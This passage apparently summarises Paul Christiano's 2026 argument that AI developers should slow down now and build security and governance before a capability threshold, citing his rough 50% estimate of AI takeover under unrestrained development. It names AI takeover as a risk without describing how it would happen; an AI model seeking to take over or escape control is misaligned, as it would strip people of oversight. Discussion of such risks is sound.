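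Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks waiting for the next threshold is a mistake. Speaking for himself in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. He expects progress to become much faster within a year or two as AI takes over AI research. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

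That figure is one expert's judgment, and people who find it far too high will see less reason to accept a slowdown today. But his argument for building safeguards before the threshold doesn't depend on it. OpenAI needed weeks to make its research clusters safe enough to restart, when people still did most of the research. If AI produces several months' worth of progress in the same few weeks, a lab that starts building safeguards at the threshold will have much further to catch up.
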